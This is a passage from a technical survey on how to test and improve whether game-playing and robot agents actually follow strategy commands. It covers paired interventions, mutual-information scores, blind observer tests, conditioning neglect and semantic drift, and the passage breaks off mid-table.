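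Lowe and colleagues found that an accidental correlation can look like communication. They trained pairs of agents to exchange messages before each move in simple games, and each agent's message was correlated with its own next move. The correlation was just as strong in another experiment, where the researchers replaced every real message with a random one before the other agent could see it. It arose because one network produced both the message and the move, and it nearly vanished when the researchers used separate networks. A planner's orders could match an executor's actions in a similar way, because both observe the same game. If the planner orders an attack whenever the army is strong, and the executor would attack then anyway, the order will seem to work.

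### Graded settings

If a command has a strength, a tester can raise it step by step and see whether the behaviour follows. If the tester plays a separate batch of matches at each of five strengths and the setting has no effect, every order of the five averages is equally likely, so the chance that they rise at every step is 1/5!, or 1 in 120. An orderly response is therefore hard to attribute to chance, and users can refer to it when choosing a setting. Sun and colleagues varied four settings one at a time, and their football team responded to each in this orderly way.

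The evidence is stronger still when several behaviours change together in the way the command implies. When Sony's researchers told their racing agents to keep a smaller sideways distance from other cars, those that started at the back gained more places, and those that started in front lost fewer. They also collided more often. Most people would expect all of these changes from a more aggressive driver.

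A weight can be too small to affect play, like the passing weight of 0.2 in the earlier worked example, so a flat stretch in the results doesn't prove that the agent ignores the setting. The tester therefore has to include the highest setting. Commands such as HEAVY and OFFENSE have no adjustable strength, so they need a different test.

Saliency uses gradients to measure how much the network's output changes per tiny change in an input. The nine most influential inputs to Sony's fighting agent by this measure were all style weights. SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to the chosen actions, ranked 16 features of the game, led by the enemy's health, above the highest-ranked style weight. Capobianco and colleagues caution that such methods don't establish causes. They are useful for finding inputs that have no influence on the network's output and so can't affect play.

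A tester can also change the command during a game. Sony's researchers told the agent to use a different weapon once the machine had lost half its health. The agent selected the new weapon after 3.5 steps on average, or 0.7 seconds, and then did nearly all its damage with it. The response is so quick and specific that the command is the only plausible cause. But a football team that moves forward a minute after the order to attack might have done so anyway, perhaps because it had just conceded a goal, so the tester has to compare that minute with the same minute played without the order.

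### Paired intervention

In a paired intervention, the tester brings the game to the same position twice, changes only the command, and compares what follows. Leenders and colleagues did this after training for five of their 16 commands. At that point, all 16 commands had success rates between 0.75 and 1.00.

They froze the executor so that it could no longer learn, and they removed the program that selects commands. The test then ran as follows:

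1. Every game opened with the same four commands: STABILIZE, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY.
2. The program waited for the first moment between ticks 250 and 900 when the player had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one soldier. Any of the tested commands was then allowed.
3. In the reference games, it issued HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY. In the other games, it replaced one of these with GROW, HEAVY, RANGED, OFFENSE or HARASS.
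4. The commands stayed fixed from then on, and the researchers usually measured behaviour over the next 300 ticks.

They played each of the six settings up to eight times against each of three opponents, coacAI, droplet and obiBotKenobi. They excluded ten games that ended or stalled before the program could issue the new commands, leaving 134. In the table, an army's position runs from 0 at its own base to 1 at the enemy's.

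| Command | What they measured | Success rate in training | Reference | With the command | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | New workers | 0.82 | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) |
| HEAVY | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
| RANGED | Ranged share of new soldiers | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
| OFFENSE | Army's position | 0.79 | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to +0.006) |
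| HARASS | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.79 | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to +0.023) |

The intervals come from bootstrapping. A program draws a new sample from the recorded pairs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For OFFENSE, even the upper end of the interval is an advance of less than 1% of the distance between the bases, so the test was precise enough to show that any effect on the army's average position was tiny.

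The researchers also scored each game for how well it matched the other commands in the same slot, in case OFFENSE had produced a different posture. OFFENSE changed none of the four posture scores by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, HEAVY and RANGED raised the score for the requested type of soldier by 0.78 and 0.80, respectively.

The commands that worked could determine whether the executor won. Against coacAI, it won all eight games with LIGHT and lost all eight with HEAVY. Against obiBotKenobi, it won all seven games with LIGHT but only one of eight with RANGED. With OFFENSE, it won all 23 games, as it had in the reference games, because the command made no visible difference.

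Obeying a command can thus badly hurt the executor's results, which anyone choosing commands needs to know. The losses are also good evidence of obedience, because an executor that built heavy soldiers only when they helped it win would not have built them against coacAI.

### Why the success rates were misleading

Leenders and colleagues give three reasons why a command with no effect could reach its target in training.

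- The rate depends on where the program issues the command. It issues OFFENSE only when the player has an army, and so mostly in positions where the criterion is easy to meet. In specially constructed positions with six soldiers, the executor met the criterion in 8 of 8 attempts, but the army advanced just as far under every other posture command. In the paired games against coacAI, which begin soon after the opening, it met the criterion in 0 of 8.
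- Default behaviour meets some criteria. An executor that plays to win already keeps its soldiers near home and its workers gathering resources, which is what DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY ask for. Some of its workers also stray into the enemy's half often enough to satisfy HARASS.
- The program rarely uses a command that does nothing. Such a command wins as often as the default, so the selector has no reason to prefer it. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the plans against coacAI. The program updates a command's multiplier only when a batch contains at least five completed attempts, so a rare command gives it little to work with.

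In each case, nothing caused the multiplier to rise. The researchers conclude that training should estimate obedience from paired interventions instead of from success rates.

Success rates can also be too low. HEAVY met its criterion in only three of six games against droplet, although every new soldier was heavy. The executor often won those games before it had time to meet the criterion.

### Opponents that cannot be replayed

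The pairing worked fully only against coacAI, where all 40 pairs of games were identical up to the new command. The other two opponents make random choices that the researchers' seeds did not control, so only 1 of 36 pairs matched against droplet and 0 of 31 against obiBotKenobi. The comparisons with these two are still fair on average, because the program assigned commands without regard to how the games were going. But they are noisier, and they don't show what a command changed in any one position.

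A real football pitch can't be reset at all. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, describe a design for such cases, which they used on language-model agents that handle tasks such as customer orders. Each time an agent proposed an action of a certain kind, a program decided at random, with equal probability, whether to have the action reviewed first. The effect they estimate is

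b(h) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h ],

where h is everything recorded up to that moment, Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same moment, but the random choice makes the two groups of moments comparable.

The football manager could use this design each time the team wins the ball in its own half. A program would choose "counter-attack" or "keep the ball" at random and record whether a long forward pass follows within five seconds. Suppose one does after 34 of 100 counter-attack orders and 12 of 100 orders to keep the ball. The estimated effect is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33. That interval assumes the recoveries are independent, but recoveries in the same match resemble one another, so a tester should calculate it by resampling whole matches.

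One match contains many such moments, so the design needs fewer matches. But an early order can affect later moments, so the design measures the effect of one order when more random orders follow it. Sawarni and colleagues can also estimate the effect of one intervention with none after it, under further assumptions. They found that effects differed considerably between kinds of action and between situations, so a single average may describe few of them well.

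### One score for a whole set of commands

These tests give a separate result for each command. To describe a whole menu with one number, a tester can use mutual information, the quantity that DIAYN's training raises, this time between the command C and the resulting behaviour B:

I(C; B) = H(B) − H(B|C).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and distinguishing four equally likely commands takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose three of the four commands produce play a and the fourth produces play b. Then a occurs three-quarters of the time, and

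H(B) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

The command determines the play, so H(B|C) is 0 and the score is 0.81. The commands convey 0.81 of a possible 2 bits, or 41%. The menu has four commands but gives the manager only two ways to play, because three of the commands produce the same play.

The percentage depends on the denominator. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) notes that mutual information can't exceed the smaller of the two entropies, here 0.81 bits, and uses this limit to compare messages of different sizes. Divided by that limit, the four commands score 100%, because nothing but the command affects the play. For a buyer who wants to know how much of the choice among commands affects play, the 2 bits are the better denominator.

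A score pooled over all situations can miss obedience altogether. Consider two invented commands that depend on where the opponents stand:

| Command | More opponents on the left | More opponents on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the open side | Right | Left |
| Attack the crowded side | Left | Right |

If the two situations are equally common, each command leads to attacks down the left half the time and down the right half the time. The pooled score is therefore 0 bits, even though the team obeys every command. Within either situation, the command determines the side, so the score is 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues describe the same problem for messages between agents. To compute their measure, the causal influence of communication, they change the message while holding the situation fixed, calculate the mutual information, and average over situations. Changing the message had almost no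 effect in 89% of cases in their smallest games and 99.9% in their largest.

The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) extends the measure to longer games by comparing the uncertainty about the receiver's actions with and without knowledge of the messages. This matters for strategy commands because a counter-attack takes many steps and its first pass may look like any other pass.

Small samples inflate the score because chance differences between commands always add to it. With four commands, four kinds of play and 40 matches, commands that had no effect on play would still score about 0.16 bits on average. A tester can measure this inflation by shuffling the command labels among the matches many times and recalculating the score each time. The real score has to be clearly higher than the shuffled scores.

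The score also ignores meaning. A team that pressed when told to retreat and retreated when told to press would get full marks.

### Asking people to name the command

People can judge whether a team's play reflects the meaning of a command in a blind test. A program picks a command at random for each match. Observers who know football but had no part in the research then watch clips, without being told the command, and choose it from a list. With four commands, an observer who identifies the right one in at least 16 of 40 clips is probably not just lucky, since guessing would do that well less than 3% of the time.

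This is the strongest test of whether a command means what people take it to mean. The random choice of command shows that the command caused the difference, and the observers supply a standard that the researchers did not build into the training. The mistakes are often more useful than the total. Here are invented results for 20 clips per command:

| Command given | Named "counter-attack" | Named "defend deep" | Named "press high" | Named "short passing" |
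|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-attack | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Defend deep | 7 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Press high | 1 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| Short passing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The observers in this example are right 66% of the time overall, but they can't recognise the counter-attack command. They see a counter-attack in 8 of 20 clips when the team is ordered to counter-attack and in 7 of 20 when it is ordered to defend deep. The manager's other three commands are recognisable.

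The clips should come from the same stages of matches against the same opponents, and they shouldn't show the score. Observers shouldn't learn whether their answers were right, because they could then come to recognise a command by an irrelevant detail, such as where one defender stands. It also helps if they describe the play in their own words before they see the list of four names, since they otherwise have to pick a name even if none fits.

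### Rules for a fair test

Most of these rules follow from what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, in the studies above.

- Measure a physical quantity other than the training criterion. The MicroRTS criterion for army composition estimates production from changes in the number of living soldiers, so it can miss a new soldier that appears just as another dies. For the paired test, the researchers counted the identification numbers that the game gives to new units.
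- Choose the reference command with care, since every effect is a difference from it. The reference for GROW was HOLD, which tells the executor to stop producing workers. The gain of 1.32 workers shows that the economy command matters, but some of it may come from HOLD suppressing production.
- Match the random seeds, then check that the paired games really are identical up to the change of command.
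- Test against several opponents and at several stages of the game. HEAVY was disastrous against coacAI and harmless against droplet, where the executor won all six games. All the new commands in the paired test arrived between ticks 250 and 900, so the test doesn't cover orders given late in a long game.
- Report uncertainty, and allow for the number of commands tested. If 16 commands all do nothing, the chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, assuming independent tests. An interval of 1.00 to 1.00 doesn't mean certainty either. An executor that disobeyed HEAVY in one game in ten would still produce 19 perfect pairs in a row about 14% of the time.
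- Include commands that reduce the chance of winning. Trial games with one command held throughout will show which these are. An agent may carry out a helpful order simply because it would have done the same thing anyway.

### Gaps in the published tests

No published system in this field has gone through the whole sequence. The table compares the three with the fullest evidence.

| Test | Football team (Sun and colleagues) | Fighting agent (Capobianco and colleagues) | MicroRTS executor (Leenders and colleagues) |
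|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate or matching statistic | Yes | Yes | All 16 commands |
| Commands against behaviours | Match statistics for six tactics | Damage under 17 commands | Behaviour scores for the tested commands |
| Graded settings | Four settings | Six styles | Commands have no strength |
| Paired intervention | None reported | None reported | Five commands |
| Blind observers | None reported | None reported | None reported |

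Human judgements elsewhere in this research were not blind. The volunteers who ranked the MiniRTS agents had given the orders themselves, and the team that built the StarCraft II assistant rated how well it followed instructions.

Even the MicroRTS test never used seven of the commands, either as the tested command or as the reference. These include FLANK, SPLIT and all three mixed armies. The test also covers only one trained executor on one map, and an executor from another training run might learn to follow different commands. The time needed for testing doesn't justify these gaps, since the whole intervention test took less than an hour, compared with about 180 hours to train the executor.

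## Why agents ignore commands, and how to prevent it

A policy can receive a command at every step and still play as if it had received none. This conditioning neglect can happen without any fault in the training program, because in many training set-ups a policy that ignores the command scores as well as any other, or nearly as well.

### When winning is the only reward

If neither the reward nor the rules of the game depend on the command c, some policy π*(a|s) that ignores c earns at least as much as any other policy. A conditioned policy that plays π* under every command earns the same, so training doesn't reward it for using c. A command can still help if its sender knows more than the player, as COPA's coach does. But the network then learns to use the command as information, and it isn't rewarded for following a command that would lose games.

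Obeying a command often makes a team lose more games. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a default strategy that wins 70% of its games averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per game, while a commanded strategy that wins 50% averages 0. The team gets more reward by ignoring the command unless the adherence reward for a game exceeds 0.4.

In practice the reward may have to be larger. If the default strategy already meets the command's criterion in 30% of games and commanded play meets it in 90%, obeying earns only 0.6b more on average from a bonus of b, so b must exceed 0.67. A bonus that is active only a quarter of the time, like AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, must be four times as large to have the same effect.

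The agent also plays the commanded strategy badly at first. If it initially wins only 20% of games that way, it earns −0.6 on average, and the bonus must exceed 1.0. With a smaller bonus, it stops following the command before it has practised enough to win 50%. Constrained training removes the need to guess the bonus size, because it raises the weight on obedience until the agent obeys often enough.

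### When the situation gives the command away

An agent that learns by imitation has no games to lose, but it can neglect commands for another reason. The command lowers the imitation penalty only if it helps to predict the expert's action. The greatest possible saving is the mutual information between action A and command C in a known situation S:

I(A; C|S) = H(C|S) − H(C|S, A) ≤ H(C|S).

If the situation already reveals the command, H(C|S) and the saving are both close to 0. Suppose that when a recorded football team stands deep, the command is "counter-attack" 95% of the time and "defend deep" 5% of the time. Then H(C|S) is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A network that never uses the command can get within 0.20 of the best possible penalty in those situations.

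The saving can be even smaller when averaged over a whole game. Once a StarCraft player has built a Stargate, flying units can be predicted from the building, so the command matters only when the player decides whether to build one. If the command saves 0.69 at one decision in 50 and nothing elsewhere, the average saving per decision is about 0.014.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) derive this bound for robots that follow written instructions. *APT* adds that training drifts towards ignoring the instruction because a policy that ignores it is simpler. This claim about how networks learn is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bound, since a policy that uses the instruction still has a slightly lower penalty.

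*LangForce* supports the argument with an experiment on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. In three groups, where each scene goes with one task, a robot policy trained without instructions succeeded 86% to almost 100% of the time, close to a policy trained with them. In the fourth group, where the same scene goes with several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy trained with instructions.

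### Robots that carry on with the old task

The clearest recent evidence that agents ignore commands comes from such robot policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them under seven kinds of change, such as new camera angles, new lighting and reworded instructions. In one rewording, a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food". Rewording reduced success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. For OpenVLA-OFT, success fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

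A small drop could mean that the policy understands language well or hardly uses it. Fei and colleagues therefore removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success in one group of tasks barely changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. The robot still picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training, when told to pick up the butter.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed one part of the task at a time. The policy π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks but 21.4% of 59 new ones in the same scenes. It succeeded 29.3% of the time when given a new object to pick up, and failed in all 260 trials when given a new place to put the object.

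These failures could also reflect a lack of skill, so it helps to know what the robot did instead. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object and recorded which object the robot went for. Both objects were visible and within reach, and all the objects had appeared in the policies' training.

| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the old object | Completed the old task |
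|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

On real robots, one of these policies completed the old task in 74% of trials and the new task in 6%, while another completed the old task in 91% and the new task in 3%.

The instruction did reach the networks, because simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the networks' internal activity identified the newly named object with high accuracy. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence also worsened the robots' performance, reducing π0.5's success on one group of tasks from 98% to 65%. A command can therefore be clearly detectable inside a network, and affect how well the network performs, without determining what it does.

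All these policies learned by imitation from data in which each scene was usually paired with one task. An executor trained on random commands, each with its own reward, doesn't have this particular problem.

### TacticCraft and a loss that is lowest when nothing changes

*TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to add commands to an already trained StarCraft II agent, the open-source DI-Star, whose network was kept frozen. Each command is a list of nine numbers, one for each of eight tactics, such as early Zergling attacks or a fast three-base economy, and one for "unclassified". To label recorded games, the researchers had language models estimate how well each build order fitted each category.

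Small added networks called adapters turn the nine numbers into adjustments to DI-Star's scores for each possible choice. DI-Star makes several choices per action, including its type, target and location, and each has its own adapter. The adapters start at zero, so at first the agent plays exactly like DI-Star. As the paper describes them, the adapters take only the nine numbers as input, so a given command shifts the scores by the same amounts in every situation. A command could make Roaches more likely throughout the game, but it couldn't add a condition such as "if the enemy attacks early".

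The paper gives this training loss:

L(φ) = E[ Σₕ αₕ KL( πₕ(a|s) ‖ πₕ,φ(a|s, τ) ) ].

Here τ is the command, φ are the adapters' weights, h runs over the choices, and αₕ sets how much each choice counts. The first policy is the original DI-Star and the second is DI-Star with adapters. A KL divergence can't be negative, and it is 0 when the two policies agree. The loss is therefore at its minimum before training starts, when the adapters do nothing. No term in the loss rewards the agent for playing the requested tactic.

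The win rate of an agent trained on this loss alone fell sharply against a strong built-in opponent, even though the training should have left the agent unchanged. The columns show how many epochs the adapters were trained for.

| Weights αₕ | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every choice | 81% | 31% | 14% |
| 0 to 10 | 83% | 36% | 14% |
| 10 for all but one choice | 87% | 27% | 18% |
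| 100 for every choice | 89% | 34% | Not given |

Something else must have changed the adapters. A settings file in the appendix contains a second list of weights, named "loss_weight", with 30 for the action type and 1 to 9 for the other choices. The text never explains this list, but it probably belongs to an imitation loss on the recorded games. Such a loss would train the adapters to use the command, because a tactic label taken from a whole game helps to predict the player's next action. The penalty for departing from DI-Star's play evidently didn't keep the agent close to it, since raising the penalty's weight a hundredfold barely slowed the decline.

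Ma and colleagues attribute the falling win rates to the agent's specialising in tactics. Win rates would also fall if the agent were simply getting worse, and neither the main text nor the appendices measure how often it played the requested tactic. Instead, the paper describes two examples. In one, a command that combined upgraded Zerglings with Lurkers led to a plan that used both. In the other, a command for a three-base economy led to an unusual number of defensive Spine Crawlers. Neither example includes a count or a comparison with another command.

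The workshop abstract for *TacticCraft* reports preserving "up to 95%" of DI-Star's win rate. That figure can only describe the early versions, whose adapters had the least time to learn. The paper lacks a simple test, which would be to play a batch of games under each of the eight tactics and have the same language models classify the resulting build orders.

### When commands change their meaning

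A command can also keep influencing agents after it has lost its meaning. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses this problem, called semantic drift, with a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both players are rewarded if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square, regardless of which message was sent.

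Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button named. They succeed if both do their part or if both fail to, because the two errors then cancel:

P(success) = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

A gradient flow describes training as a continuous movement towards higher reward. Apart from a constant that only affects the speed, it is

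dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

Each player adapts to the other. If the instructor is wrong more than half the time, the executor does better by pushing the button it wasn't told to push. Adding the two equations shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 keeps its sign and grows exponentially in magnitude, while the difference between θ_I and θ_E shrinks. So if θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, both probabilities end at 0.

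Suppose the executor has learned from people and starts at θ_E = 0.6, but the instructor starts at θ_I = 0.3. The sum is 0.9, so the meanings will drift:

| Time | θ_I | θ_E | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair finishes with a perfect score, but "push red" now makes the executor push blue, so a person who took over as instructor would always get the wrong button.

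The remedy is to train the same executor on two tasks at once. In the second task, the triangle calls for blue and the square for red, and a separate instructor gives the messages. Both instructors start at 0.3. Their errors now push the executor in opposite directions and cancel out, so θ_E doesn't move at first. Each instructor meanwhile adapts to an executor that is right 60% of the time. The first instructor's θ_I rises, because naming the right button pays in its task, and the second's falls. (It still refers to the button that was right in the first task.) This difference then pulls the executor upwards:

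θ_E(t) = ½ + 0.1 cosh(t/√2),

which only increases, until it reaches its limit. Jacob and colleagues prove that drift can't occur in this game if θ_E starts above ½ and both instructors start from the same value. The proof assumes players with one adjustable number each. It also builds in the assumption that different messages lead to different behaviour, so it doesn't cover an executor that ignores messages altogether.

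The researchers then tried the remedy in MiniRTS. The instructor and executor networks first imitated the human recordings and then trained together on wins and losses. The researchers also created versions of the game in which different units are strong. One executor trained only on the original rules, while another trained on three versions, with a separate instructor for each version.

To detect drift, they paired each executor with instructors it hadn't trained with. An executor that had developed a private code with its own instructor should do badly with others. The table shows win rates.

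| Instructor | One version, 15,000 games | One version, 45,000 games | Three versions, 45,000 games in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained on version D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on version E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained on version F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With equal practice, multitask training leads by only 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The gains over the first column are larger, but that executor had played only a third as many games. An executor that fights better would also win more with any instructor, so these figures measure drift only indirectly.

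Jacob and colleagues also compared the unit named in each order with the unit the executor trained. They added up each order's probability of producing the wrong unit, so an order that always did would add 1 to the total. The total was 2.98 for the single-version executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Orders for swordmen produced the wrong unit more often than most, because spearmen are slightly stronger and an executor that confused the two won more games. The researchers give no total for the executors before reinforcement learning, so some of these errors may have come from imitation learning.

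Training the executor on several versions of the game takes more practice. With 45,000 practice games each, the multitask executor and its own instructor won 76.5% of their games on the original rules, while the pair trained on a single version won 86.9%. The multitask executor needed three times as much practice to reach 90.6%. A designer also has to create versions of the game that reward different plans and train an instructor for each. In a football game, for example, the team could have faster forwards in one version and better passers in another.

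### Data in which the command matters

The most direct way to keep a network from ignoring commands is to show it the same situation under different commands. A network that ignores the command can then be right only part of the time. If one scene has four equally common tasks, for example, it succeeds at most 25% of the time.

This has worked on a small scale with robots. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one neglected task and raised its success rate on that task from about 4% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. When they trained on the five new tasks and all 40 original ones, success on the new tasks reached only 4%, because most of the data again came from scenes that reveal the task without the command. They used a single graphics card and about 150 scripted demonstrations for each new task in their larger data set, so more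 data and computing power might improve the results.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produces such data without new recordings. Its existing recordings of a wheeled robot had no instructions. Hindsight relabelling, in which a vision-language model writes an instruction to fit each trip, can add them, but a network can ignore an accurate label if the camera image already predicts the movement. So at points where the robot could have gone another way, *CAST* uses the model to suggest an alternative, such as turning left to a door instead of right into a hallway. A small policy trained on only six simple commands, including "turn left" and "stop", generates the matching movement. This policy is less likely to ignore its commands, because "turn left" predicts the movement in any scene.

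A robot trained on the enlarged data succeeded about twice as often as one trained without the alternatives. The method requires a large vision-language model and the extra policy. Its invented movements last only a few moments, so the training data doesn't show the robot what comes after them.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator can provide the same variety more easily. Randomly drawn commands put the agent in similar situations under different orders, and a program can also save a position and continue it under several commands. Both methods help only if the reward depends on the command. Relabelling stored play with different commands adds further variety, and it made Sony's fighting agent follow commands much more reliably. However, it needs a learning algorithm that can reuse old play.

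### Amplifying the command during play

If a command has some effect but too little, a program can enlarge it without retraining the policy. The method of Fang and colleagues computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose a robot's gripper would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction, but only 4 cm to the left when told to take an object on the right. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. Setting ω = 3 triples that shift, so the gripper moves −10 + 3 × 6 = 8 cm to the right.

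A game agent chooses between separate actions, so a designer would apply the factor to probabilities. If a counter-attack command raises the long pass from 10% to 20% and lowers the other actions in proportion, ω = 3 gives the long pass a weight of 0.10 × 2³ = 0.80 and the rest a combined weight of 0.90 × (0.80/0.90)³ = 0.63. After normalization, the long pass has a probability of 56%. If the command had no effect, the ratio of each action's probability with the command to its probability without it would be 1, and no value of ω would strengthen the command.

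The action without an instruction can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, or from a second network trained without instructions. On new tasks in familiar scenes, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials. Using the blank instruction raised this to 40.5%, and using the second network raised it to 46.3%. Task completion rose by fewer percentage points, from 13.2% to 16.8% with the blank instruction and 21.7% with the second network.

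Command dropout, which hides the command in some training examples as AlphaStar's training did, can make an agent follow commands less well, even though it seems to suit this method. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with dropout, the share of trials in which it touched the right object fell from 39.3% to 9.5% in one group of tasks, even with the amplification. They conclude that dropout weakened an already weak response to language.

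Each action took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long to compute, and a second network doubled the memory use. Too large a value of ω also made the robot clumsy. But the method combines well with better data. In a test with a real robot, each familiar task had 20 demonstrations and each neglected task had at most two. The table shows the combined results for four neglected tasks.

| Demonstrations per neglected task | Successes without amplification | Successes with amplification |
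|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

### Training the network to reveal its command

A designer can also reward behaviour from which another network could work out the command. This is DIAYN's idea, applied to commands that already have a meaning. *LangForce* uses the identity

log π(a|s, c) − log p(a|s) = log p(c|a, s) − log p(c|s),

where p(a|s) describes how the agent acts without a command. The right-hand side is large when the action makes the command much easier to guess than the situation alone does. The training program adds this quantity to the imitation objective, using the policy's own language model to estimate how predictable the instruction is.

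On one set of simulated tasks, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. About two points of that gain came from a change to the network's structure, and the rest came from the added objective. A test with four real vegetables gives better evidence that the agent follows commands, because the demonstrations for all of them came from the same scene and only the instruction specified which one to pick up. Success in that test rose from 59% to 81% over 120 trials.

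The method adds a second pass through part of the network during training, which the researchers consider a marginal increase in computation, and adds nothing at run time. For a game team, it has the same weakness as learned codes, since a trivial detail such as one defender's position could reveal the command. The designer would again have to limit what the guessing network receives.

### Rewarding the effect of the command

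These repairs strengthen the link between command and action, but training may still measure obedience by success rates, and several MicroRTS commands met their target rates without changing how the agent played. Leenders and colleagues propose estimating obedience from paired interventions instead. The program would regularly freeze the policy, play on from the same position with and without the command, and raise the command's weight if the two runs differed too little. They haven't yet trained an agent this way.

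The extra computing seems manageable. The test of five commands took less than an hour, so repeating it every ten hours of a 180-hour training run would add at most 10% to the training time. Testing all 16 commands would take roughly three times as long. If the game doesn't allow exact restarts, the program needs many more matches to detect the same effect.

Training a team on the difference between its play with and without a command creates a new loophole. If the command is "pass more", the team can widen the gap by passing less when it has no command. The designer would also have to check default play, for instance by requiring the team to keep its usual win rate and number of passes without commands.

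## Commands and situations that training did not cover

A team that follows its commands in training can still mishandle a request it has never practised. Four things can be new, and an agent may handle one but fail at another.

| What is new | Football example |
|---|---|
| The command's value | Formation at 1.3, when training used 0 to 1 |
| The combination of commands | A high defence plus tight spacing, when training raised one setting at a time |
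| The situation | A familiar command against an unfamiliar style of opponent |
| The timing | A new command at half-time, when training kept one command per match |

An ordinary policy network turns any numbers it receives as a command into action probabilities, even if training did not cover that command. It may blend the behaviours it learned for similar commands, repeat one familiar behaviour, or act unlike anything it learned.

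### Between the trained values and beyond them

Sun and colleagues' football team changed its play smoothly as a setting rose from 0 to 1, but some other networks don't blend learned behaviors in this way. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) tested a robot policy that generates movements from camera images. When a cup stood midway between two positions used in training, the robot almost exactly repeated one of its training movements. It did the same when the researchers showed it pictures of a cat and a dog.

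A policy can still strongly favor a few actions when it receives an unfamiliar command. In *TMRL* (2026), a policy trained to reach goals in a maze received a new goal in a larger maze. Its action probabilities stayed concentrated on a few moves, which weren't enough to reach the goal. A program that detects failures by checking whether probability is spread across many actions would miss this kind of failure.

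Smooth behaviour between trained values says little about what happens outside them. Suppose a team's passes per match follow one of these two invented formulas, where c is the passing command:

- passes = 130 + 20c
- passes = 130 + 20c − 100 × max(0, c − 1)

The two formulas give the same result for c from 0 to 1, so no amount of training in that range can distinguish them. At c = 1.5, the first gives 160 passes and the second 110. Many networks, including the one in Sony's fighting agent, contain parts that bend this way.

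Capobianco and colleagues warn that control is reliable only while the settings stay within the trained ranges. Those ranges can be lopsided. The melee weight, for example, runs from −0.375 to 7.5, so the agent has practised strong requests to use the spear but only mild requests to avoid it. A user who wants to ban the spear therefore can't rely on a setting of −7.5.

Changing the sign of a setting can also produce a different kind of play. Sony's racing agent drives carefully when its tyre-saving weights are positive but slides through corners when they are negative. Its training also covered negative weights, but someone who had seen only the positive range might have expected them to produce slightly faster laps.

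Amplifying a command can also take a policy outside its training data. Across 17 simulated tasks, *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) found that stronger amplification improved performance but sometimes reduced it past a certain point. The actions had probably moved too far from those in the data.

### Two familiar commands at once

Sony's fighting agent almost never trained on commands that combined exactly two styles. Capobianco and colleagues tested it on 16 such pairs, each combining a weapon or traps with an ammunition element, such as fire. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in its group for 15 pairs, and the requested element did so for 12. In the other cases, the requested option came second. Win rates ranged from 0.88 to 0.98.

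These counts hide large differences. The table compares average damage per battle when users request two styles together and when they request each one alone.

| Pair | Weapon or traps: together | Alone | Element: together | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
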